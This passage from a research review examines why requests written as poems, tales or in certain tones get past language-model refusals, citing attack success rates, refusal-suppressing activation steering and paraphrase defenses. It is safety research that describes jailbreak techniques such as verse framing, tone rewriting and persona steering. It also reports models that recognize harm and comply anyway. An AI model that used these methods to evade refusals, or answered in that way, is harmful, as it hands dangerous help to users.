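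But both groups of harmful requests had a refusal rate of 100%, so the test could not show whether alarming words make refusal more likely. The study therefore repeated it on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. That model refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. If the groups were again 120 requests each, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

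The 59% for alarming but harmless requests in Qwen is an upper limit on the effect of alarming words, as the study acknowledges. Those requests came from XSTest and the plain ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, so the two sets differ in style as well as vocabulary. In SmolLM2, only 12% of the alarming but harmless requests led to a refusal.

These findings are compatible with those of Klerings and colleagues because the two studies removed different cues. The vocabulary test used harmful requests from AdvBench, which are written as commands, so removing the alarming words still left a plain description of the harm and the grammar of a command. Klerings and colleagues changed the grammar but largely kept the words that described the harm. Differences between the models may also have affected the results, since the vocabulary test used two very small models, neither of which was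 in the grammar study.

### How training attaches refusals to words

*Refuse without Refusal* shows how a word can become a cue for refusal. The researchers trained several copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests. For each copy, they chose one word, such as "shoot" or "steal", and added a stock refusal only to the answers whose request contained it, about 51 in all. The other answers explained the danger without one. They then tested every copy on harmless questions containing these words, such as where to shoot a good photo.

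For each of the five words tested, the copy trained with stock refusals for that word answered the fewest harmless questions containing it. The copy trained to refuse on "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% to 90% for the other copies. For "money" the difference was smaller, 36% against 42%. With 50 questions per word, the individual differences are uncertain, but all five go in the same direction.

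Llama answered fewer of the alarming but harmless XSTest questions when its training answers all began with the same phrase, even when that phrase was not a refusal. It answered 71% when the training answers contained only reasons, 39% when a stock refusal came first, and 44% when "Thank you for asking!" replaced the refusal. An identical opening may be easy for the model to predict from whatever words the requests have in common. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%, still below the 71% reached with no stock phrase.

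Harmless parts of a harmful request can also become cues for refusal. If every request for a nut recipe in the kitchen assistant's training data mentions a birthday, the assistant might decline to help with a nut-free birthday cake. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless remainders before safety training and 71% afterward, even though the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers.

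The researchers then reworded the remainders in three steps, each further from the original. After a light paraphrase, the refusal rate was almost unchanged at 71%. It fell to 64% in the second step and 45% in the third, which also removed some of the people, objects or actions mentioned. This result fits poorly with a strict version of the surface-cue explanation, because the model's refusals seem to have depended more on the situation described than on the exact words.

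Xue and colleagues also trained models on these remainders paired with helpful answers. 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 ordinary ones. On grade-school math problems, the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1%. A model that refuses nearly all math problems is an extreme case, but the comparison suggests that harmless examples help most when they resemble the harmful ones. The ASR rose slightly on all three tests of harmful requests, reaching 8% on one.

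Current commercial models seem to have largely overcome the crudest form of this problem. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public tests and found that they made few mistakes on the classic over-refusal tests. But developers have known about these tests for years and may have trained their models to handle the kinds of wording they contain. Models that do well on them may still respond to subtler cues, including grammatical ones.

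### How several cues could combine

The results are easier to reconcile if a model adds up several kinds of evidence and refuses when the total is high enough. We can illustrate this with the kitchen assistant that declines recipes with nuts:

$$\text{score} = 5h + 2c + 2w, \qquad \text{decline if score} \geq 6$$

Here h is how strongly the assistant registers that a recipe contains nuts, from 0 to 1. The variable c is 1 if the request is a command and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 if the request contains the letters "nut" and 0 otherwise. The weights are invented. Frangipane is an almond filling. Butternut squash contains no nuts, but the assistant half registers it as if it did.

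| Request | h | c | w | Score | Response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Give me a recipe for hazelnut torte. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Declines |
| Give me a recipe for frangipane tart. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Declines |
| How do I make hazelnut torte? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | Declines |
| How do I make frangipane tart? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Answers, wrongly |
| Give me a recipe for butternut squash soup. | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | Declines, wrongly |
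| How do I make butternut squash soup? | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | Answers |
| Give me a recipe for tomato soup. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Answers |

Removing the nut word from a command has no visible effect, just as removing alarming words made no difference in Qwen. The assistant fails only when both the nut word and the command form are missing, even though it still registers the nuts. It also wrongly refuses the harmless request when that request is phrased as a command, much as Klerings and colleagues found more over-refusal for commands than for questions.

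A formula like this can fit many results with freely chosen weights, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could write each harmful and harmless request in four versions, with or without alarming words and as a command or a question. No published study seems to have varied both cues this way. If the effects of the two cues add together, removing both should weaken refusal much more than removing either one, at least in models that refuse nearly everything to begin with.

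### What carries over to poems

Grammar alone cannot explain the main poetry results, because many of the poems kept the command. Bisconti and colleagues ended each hand-written poem with one explicit instruction. Their harmless example is about a baker at work and ends with a request, beginning with "Describe", for the method for making a layered cake. They also gave the rewriting model five of the hand-written poems, including their closing instructions, as style examples. The ASR on the benchmark still rose by 35 points.

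The command may have less effect in a poem, though. It takes up a line or two at the end of a text that is otherwise description, and the poems were much longer than the prose prompts. Klerings and colleagues strengthened the command feature at every token of the prompt, so we can't infer from their result how much a single closing command would contribute. Researchers could check by measuring the same feature in matched prose and verse.

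A simple behavioral test would also be possible. The sponge-cake stanza near the start of this reference ends with a statement, "and how to build it I would like to know," which could be changed to a command, "so tell me how to build it, row by row," with the rest of the poem unchanged. If the command form matters in verse, a model should refuse harmful poems more often when they end with a command. It should also mistakenly refuse more poems that look alarming but are harmless.

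Vocabulary is a more likely cause, because poems usually replace the plain words for a harmful thing. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that moving harmful terms from the prose into the matching poems changed whether Qwen3-14B answered safely, while exchanging fairly neutral words did not. This can be reconciled with the 100% refusal rate for harmful requests without alarming words, because those requests still described the harm literally, whereas a poem may remove the literal description along with the alarming words.

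The vocabulary result is hard to interpret because putting a plain word back into a poem restores a familiar cue and also makes the poem's meaning clearer. If the model then refuses, it may have answered the original poem because the cue was missing, as the surface-cue explanation holds, or because it did not fully detect the harm behind the metaphor.

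## Third explanation: metaphor makes the harm harder to recognize

A metaphorical request describes its subject in words that belong to another. The sponge-cake stanza used the phrase "golden rounds" and never mentioned cake. A model has to connect the rounds with cake layers before it can supply the recipe, and it would have to make a similar connection to recognize the danger in a harmful request. According to the metaphor explanation, models make this connection too weakly or too late to refuse.

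A metaphor also brings its own associations. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a harmless example in which calling the same problem a "beast" or a "virus" activated different concepts in a reasoning model. The model gave harsher policy advice with the beast metaphor and more constructive suggestions with the virus metaphor. In a harmful poem, concepts related to the metaphor's subject might similarly displace those related to the danger, although this example concerns advice rather than refusal.

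### Three versions of the explanation

This explanation has three versions, which make different predictions about the harmfulness signal. In the missed-meaning version, the model never works out the harmful meaning. In the late-recognition version, it works out the meaning only after it has started to answer. In the dilution version, it detects the harm in time but only weakly, because the harmful part is a small share of a long figurative text.

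| Version | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed meaning | As low as for a similar harmless poem | Stays low |
| Late recognition | As low as for a similar harmless poem | Rises as the answer spells out the content |
| Dilution | Lower than in prose, but higher than for a harmless poem | Rises if the answer is mostly about the harmful subject |

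We can illustrate dilution with the kitchen assistant, whose nut projection was 7.8 for the average nut request and 2.8 for the average nut-free one. Suppose the projection of a poem is a weighted average, in which the line about hazelnuts has weight *w* and the other lines look nut-free:

$$\text{projection} = 7.8w + 2.8(1 - w) = 2.8 + 5w$$

The probe's threshold was 5.3, so the assistant detects the nuts only if *w* is at least 0.5. In a four-line poem with equal weights, *w* is 0.25 and the projection is 4.05, which is too low. But attention lets a model give some lines more weight than others. If the hazelnut line had 60% of the weight, the projection would be 5.8, which is high enough.

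Dilution should also occur without metaphor, so surrounding a plain request with harmless prose description should weaken the signal about as much as a poem of the same length does. The other two versions don't predict this, because the plain request is still easy to understand.

### Harmful answers and missed meaning

The missed-meaning version has trouble explaining high attack success rates, though it can explain some low ones. To give a substantive harmful answer, a model must at some point have identified the request in the poem. A model that took every metaphor literally would reply about bakers or gardens, and judges would count those replies as safe.

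This version could still hold if a model can understand a request without recognizing that it is harmful. The kitchen assistant might work out that a poem describes frangipane and supply a good recipe without connecting frangipane with almonds, the reason to decline the request.

This seems to happen in at least some models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that process images and sound as well as text, used separate questions to test whether models recognized the harm in a request. When a user wanted to record someone secretly, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a harmful answer and also failed these questions. Gemini correctly identified the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, but gave concrete help anyway. Baichuan refused, but classified the request as harmless when questioned.

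Taken together, the models refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4% of the rest. So failing to recognize harm probably contributes to harmful answers, but it can't be the whole cause, since the models answered about half of the requests whose harm they did understand. The requests were not figurative, so these proportions may not apply to poems.

A model must understand a metaphor to answer the harmful request behind it, but there are two ways it could do so and still fail to refuse. It may recognize the harm too late, because it works out the metaphor while writing the answer. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal can return during the answer, though they did not test poems. Alternatively, the metaphor may weaken the signal of harm, even if the model understands the request well.

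### Measurements of the harmfulness signal

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) was an early study of whether attacks lower the harmfulness signal. It tested four chat models, now old, with 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. To find a harmfulness direction, it compared each harmful question with a harmless version that kept most of its words and sentence structure, so the direction was less likely to represent only vocabulary.

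In most of the models, successful attacks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop had no clear relationship to how well an attack worked. One attack succeeded against Qwen1.5 14B 97% of the time but lowered the signal relatively little. Another, labeled "poems", caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. That attack asked the model to write verse as one of several writing tasks, so it is weak evidence about requests that are themselves written in verse.

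These results are harder to interpret because Ball and colleagues measured activations at the marker that ends the user's instruction. Research from the same year had linked activations there to the decision to refuse, so some of the apparent drop in harmfulness may have been a drop in the refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. They also measured only successful attacks, so we can't tell whether failed attacks lowered the measured signal just as much.

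In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that wording harmful requests less explicitly, without changing their intent, weakened a model's internal harm signal and made the model answer more often. This supports the general idea behind the metaphor explanation, although less explicit wording isn't necessarily figurative.

### Figurative language and judgments of severity

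If metaphor makes harm harder to notice, models should also underestimate the harm when asked to judge a text rather than answer it. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 1,049 suicide-related memes. Annotators, including a psychologist, labeled each meme for metaphor, puns and irony, and rated its severity on a scale adapted from a clinical one. The researchers then asked models to assign the same labels.

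Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at rating severity, underestimated it more often for memes with metaphors (a reported rate of 83%) than for those without (55%). Chen and colleagues found that the problem persisted even when models correctly identified the figurative language. They infer that models have difficulty linking an indirect expression to the right level of severity, as well as recognizing that it is figurative. This resembles the dilution version, in which the model understands the text but the harm registers too weakly.

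The evidence for metaphor is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the 83% represents five memes out of six. The counts add up to 55 of the 208 test memes, about as many as the model misjudged, so the percentages appear to be the share of its errors that were underestimates. Across the whole test set, the model underestimated about 16% of memes with metaphors and 15% of those without, which is practically no difference. A gap remains for irony and sarcasm, at about 17% of memes with them and 8% of those without.

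Chen and colleagues also tested Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. Among memes that the annotators placed at the same severity level, the service tended to give figurative ones lower self-harm scores. But the levels are broad, so the figurative memes may have been somewhat milder.

These models were classifying memes, many of which combine text with an image, and did not have to decide whether to refuse a request. A model could underestimate a meme's severity and still refuse a harmful poem, or rate a poem's severity accurately and answer it anyway.

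### When a model has to infer the harm

The closest parallel to figurative requests comes from studies in which the model must infer an unstated harmful purpose. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on 100 harmful objectives. In one condition the prompt stated the objective outright, and in three others the model had to infer it from incomplete information. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe only if it received the highest score for fulfilling the objective.

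With no other text in the prompt, the models gave no unsafe answers when the objective was stated. When they had to infer it, the average rate of unsafe answers was between 40% and 48%, depending on how much inference was needed. The objective was the same in both cases, so making a model work out the harm can greatly weaken refusal.

Fu and colleagues then used harmless objectives, presented in the same way, to check whether the models could make these inferences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b inferred 95% to 100% of them. In the most demanding condition, it inferred every harmless objective but gave unsafe answers to 60% of the harmful ones. This is further evidence against the simple version of the missed-meaning explanation, though success with a harmless objective doesn't show what the model inferred about a harmful one.

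The study also tested the effect of length by placing a stated objective in about 64,000 tokens of text from books. The average rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0% to 5%. The harmful part was a far smaller share of these prompts than of any poem in the poetry research, so dilution by length alone seems a poor general explanation. Models differed, however, and Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to 45% of the stated objectives in the long texts.

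Dilution could still matter in poems. The book passages had nothing to do with the objective, so a model could largely ignore them. But a poem's figurative lines may contain part of the request, so the model would have to use them to understand it, even though they also suggest a harmless subject.

### Stating the harm in plain words

If metaphor makes the harm harder to recognize, adding a literal paraphrase to a harmful poem should make the model refuse again. No published experiment appears to have tested this while leaving everything else unchanged, but related experiments suggest that plain statements often help.

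*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks in which the danger is apparent only when information from two separate pages is combined. In one task, an agent books a spa session for a client. According to one page, the hot tub is at 40°C. According to another, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The user means no harm, and neither page contains a warning.

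Across the open-weight and flagship models, the agents took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating both facts, they took it in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. The agents also completed more than 90% of matching safe tasks, so they weren't just refusing everything. The added sentence helped two models trained specifically to operate computers much less, or not at all.

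This resembles what the metaphor explanation predicts, because the sentence only connected facts that were already there. But the agents often recognized the danger when the researchers asked about the same pages, so they had the necessary knowledge. The sentence also stopped the agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was on a page they had to read. A paraphrase added to a poem might likewise work partly because it is prominent, and not just because it makes the meaning clearer.

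A plain restatement doesn't always restore refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused a prompt containing a proposition but answered when the prompt questioned it. The model still answered when the prompt questioned the proposition and then explicitly affirmed it. Its activations also remained different from those for the original prompt, and adding this difference back restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. So two prompts can endorse the same proposition in plain language but leave the model in different states. The cases were chosen because they showed this mismatch, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

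For poetry, a good test would clarify the metaphor without adding a familiar cue. Suppose someone asks the kitchen assistant for a torte made with "brown pearls that squirrels hide". A note could say that the pearls are filberts. Filberts are hazelnuts, so this note makes the meaning plain without containing the letters "nut". A different note could ask the assistant to give the recipe "in a nutshell", which adds the letters without explaining the metaphor.

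| Addition to the poem | Metaphor explanation predicts | Surface-cue explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | Answers |
| "The pearls are filberts." | Declines | Answers |
| "Put it in a nutshell." | Answers | Declines |

When Sorokoletova and colleagues exchanged words, they changed the cue and how clear the meaning was at the same time. Researchers would also need to add similar notes to harmless poems, in case any explanatory note makes a model more cautious.

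### Reasoning before answering

If metaphor weakens refusals mainly because models recognize the harm too late, reasoning should restore many of those refusals. An ordinary model has to recognize the harm while it processes the request, before it writes the first word of its answer. A reasoning model can first work out what the poem means, which gives it another chance to recognize the harm.

Fu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. Averaged over short and long prompts, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to 73% of the inferred objectives with low reasoning effort, 35% with medium and 20% with high. They also examined the written reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on prompts with about 16,000 tokens of text:

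| Reasoning effort | Safe (%) | Failed to identify the harm (%) | Warned but complied (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 7 | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Medium | 60 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| High | 76 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had previously failed to identify the harm. This is the best evidence here that failing to recognize harm can cause harmful answers and that more time to think can reduce such failures. However, Fu and colleagues note that their analysis of the reasoning is observational. Greater effort may also have changed how the model applied its safety rules.

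Reasoning helped the agents in Zhou and colleagues' study too, but less completely. The open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When reasoning models still took the harmful action, they had often recognized the danger and written down the conflict beforehand. They did so in 81% to 87% of the harmful runs of one DeepSeek model and in 50% to 69% for the other reasoning models examined.

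*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a similar pattern inside reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests. A probe trained to predict refusal gave high scores through most of the reasoning, comparable to those of safer models, but the scores dropped abruptly just before the answer. The researchers take the high scores as a sign that the model had recognized the harm. This is an inference, because the probe measured refusal rather than harmfulness. Still, if the model had recognized the harm only late in its reasoning, we would expect the scores to rise just before the answer.

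The results for poetry itself are mixed, since Kimi K2 Thinking was safer than the ordinary Kimi K2 only on the machine-written poems. Sorokoletova and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off, so their results can't show whether reasoning would have helped. A more informative test would be to run one model on the same poems with and without reasoning, and record whether its reasoning states the literal request, identifies the harm, or does both. If the model states the request correctly but misses the harm, that would support the revised version of the missed-meaning explanation. If it identifies the harm and answers anyway, something other than metaphor prevented the refusal.

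Even a large benefit from reasoning would not support the metaphor explanation over the surface-cue explanation, because restating the request plainly can restore both its meaning and the cues. Researchers could use the filbert test here too, checking whether the reasoning uses the word "hazelnuts" or only "filberts" before the assistant declines.

### Model size

Differences in model size are even weaker evidence. If small models can't decode the poems, as Bisconti and colleagues suggested, medium-sized ones might understand the request but miss the harm, and large ones might recognize both. The attack success rate would then rise with size before falling, so the explanation fits both the GPT-5 models, whose rate rose with size, and the gpt-oss models, whose rate fell. A more useful test would be to ask each model to paraphrase harmless poems of similar difficulty and, separately, to judge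 whether the attack poems are harmful.

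## Fourth explanation: models learned that art may transgress

People accept things in poems, plays and tales that would alarm them in a letter. An actor who admits to a murder on stage, for example, isn't confessing to one. According to the cultural-license explanation, language models have learned this norm and apply it to requests. Such a model would detect a harmful request in a poem but answer anyway because it treats the poem as art.

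### Where the idea comes from

This explanation comes from a comparison Bisconti and colleagues made with folktales, which they describe as "culturally sanctioned containers" for dangerous material. They offer this as an analogy and don't test it. They explain their results by mismatched generalization and competing objectives instead. They also write that a frame "licenses" the model to reconstruct harmful content, but the frame they mean is the task of literary analysis, not the story's standing as art.

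Bisconti and colleagues also mention the related possibility that models treat safety policies as not applying inside stories, games and simulations. This would only require the model to treat the content as unreal. It could help explain the tales, but it fits the poems less well, because a rhymed request for a recipe is not fiction. The research on poems and tales seems to contain no fuller defense or direct rebuttal of cultural license.

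A model could learn the norm from pretraining text, which includes tragedies and crime novels along with reviews that praise them. All of the models learned from text of this kind, but verse affected some companies' models far more than others'. If pretraining is the source, post-training must have suppressed the norm in some models or strengthened it in others.

Models may also learn from preference training that art can transgress. The graders who rank answers may prefer a grim short story to a refusal, and the model is trained on their rankings but not their reasons. It could therefore learn to answer creative requests whatever they contain. Researchers could check this in open preference data by comparing how often graders chose an answer over a refusal for creative requests and for practical requests on the same subjects.

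### What published policies allow

Models could also learn the norm from developers' written policies, which make explicit exceptions for art. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* generally prohibits erotica and extreme gore but allows them in appropriate contexts, including art, science, history and news. The exception may not cover everything a user requests, however. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply is a story without explicit detail.

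The rule on illegal activity has no such exception for art. Under this rule, the model should refuse to give guidance, instructions or actionable steps, and in the examples the right response depends on the user's intent. The model should calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" for someone who asks only about the geometry, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. The rules on extremist and hateful material allow factual or critical discussion, for instance in education, but don't mention art.

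OpenAI released a revised version of the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, one of which is minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar," with the red lines unchanged. The distinction between sensitive content and practical help therefore probably remains, though its wording may have changed.

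Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its constitution tells Claude that someone may use a creative project as a shield, and its general advice on weighing harms leads to much the same line as OpenAI's. A novelist can show a character poisoning a rival without giving readers a working method, so a model can usually help with the scene and leave the method out.

In the poetry study, verse weakened refusals least for sexual content. If models had learned from policies like OpenAI's that art may transgress, verse should have weakened refusals most in that category, where art has an explicit exception. Verse also weakened refusals less in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than in any other company's. This evidence is only indirect, because the figures for each hazard combine models from nine companies, and the models may have learned from earlier policies or none. Still, it gives little reason to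 think that models learned this mainly from written policies.

Another provision may be more relevant to the tales. OpenAI lets the model translate, summarize or analyze sensitive material the user has supplied, on the grounds that the user already has it. The model may not add new prohibited content or fill in missing parts, and the exception doesn't override the rule on illegal activity. A model that had learned this exception too broadly might analyze a harmful story it should have declined. That could help explain why GPT-5 did so much worse on the tales than on the hand-written poems. If so, the effect would come from supplying a text to work on, and a technical manual should produce it as much as a story does.

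### Depicting an act and explaining how to do it

The human norm allows a play to include a bomb-maker, but few people would say it allows the play to include working instructions for a bomb. A model that had learned this norm accurately would refuse fewer artistic requests without giving more usable help, so its attack success rate (ASR) would hardly rise. This explanation can account for the poetry results only if models learned a cruder rule, under which artistic form excuses almost anything.

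The kitchen assistant that declines nut recipes can illustrate the difference.

| Request | Assistant with the accurate norm | Assistant with the cruder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prose request for a hazelnut torte recipe | Declines | Declines |
| Prose request for a scene in which a baker makes the torte | Writes the scene without a usable recipe | Writes the scene and includes the recipe if asked |
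| Rhymed request for the recipe | Declines | Gives the recipe |
| Rhymed request for the scene | Writes the scene without a usable recipe | Writes the scene and includes the recipe if asked |

A test like this would need to score each answer on whether the model refused and on whether a reader could use the reply as instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) alone would count both a refusal and a harmless scene as failed attacks.

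The poems in the main experiments belong in the third row because they asked for practical help rather than art. The cultural-license explanation predicts that requests for art should weaken refusals even more, because the license applies more clearly to them. No study of poems or tales appears to have compared the two kinds of request using the same harmful content. Without that comparison, the high ASR for poems asking for practical help fits the cruder rule and the other three explanations equally well.

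### Artistic purpose without artistic form

If refusals weaken because models give art special standing, verse should be only one way to produce the effect. A plain statement that the user is writing a play should work about as well, provided the model treats it as true. The surface-cue explanation predicts a smaller effect, because the rest of the request keeps its usual words and grammar. The metaphor explanation also predicts little change, because the harmful request is still literal.

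This prediction is also untested, since Bisconti and colleagues report no results for ordinary fictional requests. A fair test would keep the harmful request word for word and add either an artistic purpose or an equally long, equally polite purpose unrelated to art. Without that comparison, a higher attack success rate might only mean that models comply more often when given any reason.

The best evidence that models can make exceptions like this comes from the past-tense study, in which OpenAI's early reasoning models sometimes excused a harmful request as history. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in models' written reasoning about harmful poems. If a model often identified the danger and then excused it as literature, that would support cultural license much more directly than another high ASR. A failure to mention art would be weaker evidence against the explanation, because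 a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affected its answer.

### Do esteemed genres work better?

A model that defers to art might defer more to a sonnet than to an advertising jingle. Bisconti and colleagues hint at this when they call their poems and tales "culturally elevated" prompts. However, the tales were all cyberpunk, a popular branch of science fiction, and they had a higher average ASR than the hand-written poems. The tales' extra analysis task could explain the difference, so the comparison is poor evidence about genre.

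Galisai and colleagues' results for five styles also show no advantage for literary prestige. Stream of consciousness, which many readers associate with Joyce and Virginia Woolf, had the lowest ASR, and theological debate, which has prestige but isn't art, had the highest. These prompts also came with interpretive tasks, and some of the styles may simply have been harder to understand.

A genre's prestige may also be a poor measure of how far it is allowed to transgress. Limericks have little literary standing but a long tradition of obscenity, and readers expect more disturbing content from horror stories than from nature poetry. A model that had learned these norms in detail might refuse a limerick less often than a hymn. In a better experiment, researchers would ask people how far each genre may transgress, then check whether the ratings predict a model's refusals among texts of similar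 length and difficulty. None of the studies of poems, tales or styles has done this.

### Tones of voice that carry no artistic license

Some changes of style weaken refusals even though nobody regards the changes as art. Conditional grammar weakened refusals in all 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) studied tone. They rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections in 11 tones, using either fixed sentence patterns or GPT-4.1, then tested the rewritten requests on 16 models, mostly open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

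The reported increases of up to 57 percentage points appear to compare the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the 11 tones with the share that succeeded in a single attempt in neutral wording. The rates for individual tones are much lower. The table gives them for two of the collections, along with neutral rates averaged across the 16 models.

| Tone | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on MultiJail (%) |
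|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| Curious | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Fearful | 13.2 | 6.9 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Sad | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Threatening | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Scolding | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Compared with neutral wording, curious, fearful and compassionate wording raised the ASR by only two or three points, and hostile wording lowered it. This comparison is not very reliable, because on the third collection, JailbreakHub, every tone had an ASR between 10% and 13% while the neutral average was 32%. The gap is so large that the published tables may be based on different ways of counting answers. Comparisons between tones are more reliable. On HarmBench, curious requests succeeded six times as often as passive-aggressive ones.

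Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate politeness, curiosity and vulnerability with people who deserve help. Their results support this better for curiosity and fear than for politeness, which scored below neutral wording. The suggestion resembles cultural license, in which models also learn from human writing to cooperate with certain ways of speaking. Art might be one of several such styles. But a theory that covers every style a model has learned to treat favorably would be very hard to disprove, and it would no longer explain anything specific to art.

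These results show that a style with no artistic standing can affect refusals. Artistic standing could still have an effect, and tone alone accounts for far less than the 35 points that verse added in the poetry study. Many poems have a tender or wistful tone, which could contribute to their effect. Researchers could separate tone from artistic standing by putting the same requests into both tender and scolding poems. If artistic standing matters most, the scolding poems should work nearly as well as the tender ones.

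Panda and Rai also tested a defense in which GPT-4.1 restated each request in neutral language before the model saw it. On HarmBench, this lowered the average ASR of the GPT-4.1 rewrites across the 16 models from 36% to 11%, about the same as for the original requests. A similar step might well protect models against poems, but its success wouldn't favor any one explanation, because a plain restatement removes the artistic form, restores the usual wording and spells out the metaphors all at once.

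### How a frame could stop a refusal from appearing

The cultural license explanation requires that a model can recognize harm and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, describe a possible mechanism. They looked in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a direction representing a compliant persona, a character that does as it is told. To find it, they compared each model's activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions.

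This direction was not simply refusal in reverse. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful prompts, then tried to bring refusals back. In some runs they added the refusal direction as well. In others they removed the persona direction with this operation, where v̂ is the direction at length 1:

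$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Intervention | Llama refused (%) | Qwen refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
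| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes a refusal in its earlier layers and that the persona then blocks it from reaching the answer. Adding more of the refusal signal at layer 14 didn't help, but adding it at layer 22 did.

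Part of this pattern follows from where they added the persona. In the layer 18 row, they removed the direction before adding the persona, so the removal could not have restored refusals. The near-complete recovery at layer 20 is almost guaranteed by arithmetic, because removing a direction also removes anything previously added along it. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Adding (1.8, 2.4) along that direction first gives (6.8, 7.4), but removing the direction still leaves (0.8, −0.6).

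The recovery at layer 22 is more informative because the model had already processed the added persona for two layers, and most of the persona's effect evidently still depended on that one direction. The random direction is a weak control, though, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the activations, so removing it changes very little. Removing another meaningful direction, such as one for formality, would have been a stricter test.

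Fewer refusals also didn't always mean more harmful answers. With the persona added, 56% of Llama's outputs were incoherent or otherwise broken, and 42% counted as bypassing refusal. This suggests that the intervention pushed the model well outside its normal range, so an ordinary prompt might never have such an effect.

A poem would have to produce a similar change through its words alone. Chua and colleagues found something like this for persona framing, which lowered Llama's refusal signal before the answer but left its harmfulness signal high. Zhong and Li show that a frame could block refusals in two fairly small models. They used no literary prompts, so they did not test whether art has this effect, and they did not measure harmfulness separately.

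The same method could be adapted to test whether recognizing art makes a model less likely to refuse. Researchers could find the direction in the model's activations that separates harmless poems from prose versions of the same content, then remove it while the model reads a harmful poem. If the model began to refuse, but still answered harmless poems, its recognition of the poem as a poem would have helped prevent the refusal. But the direction might represent line breaks or unusual vocabulary rather than art. The evidence for cultural license would be stronger if removing the direction also restored refusals of plain prose requests whose only link to art is a stated artistic purpose.

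## What changes inside a model when a harmful request arrives as verse

Sorokoletova and colleagues made the closest study of how a model processes harmful poems, using Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tested it on the benchmark that Bisconti and colleagues had used. The attack success rate was 10.44% for 1,197 prose prompts and 46.92% for 1,200 machine-written poems, but the 20 hand-matched pairs produced six unsafe answers in prose and seven in verse. The findings from the larger set may therefore partly reflect the automatic rewriting rather than verse in general.

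### Testing poetic devices one at a time

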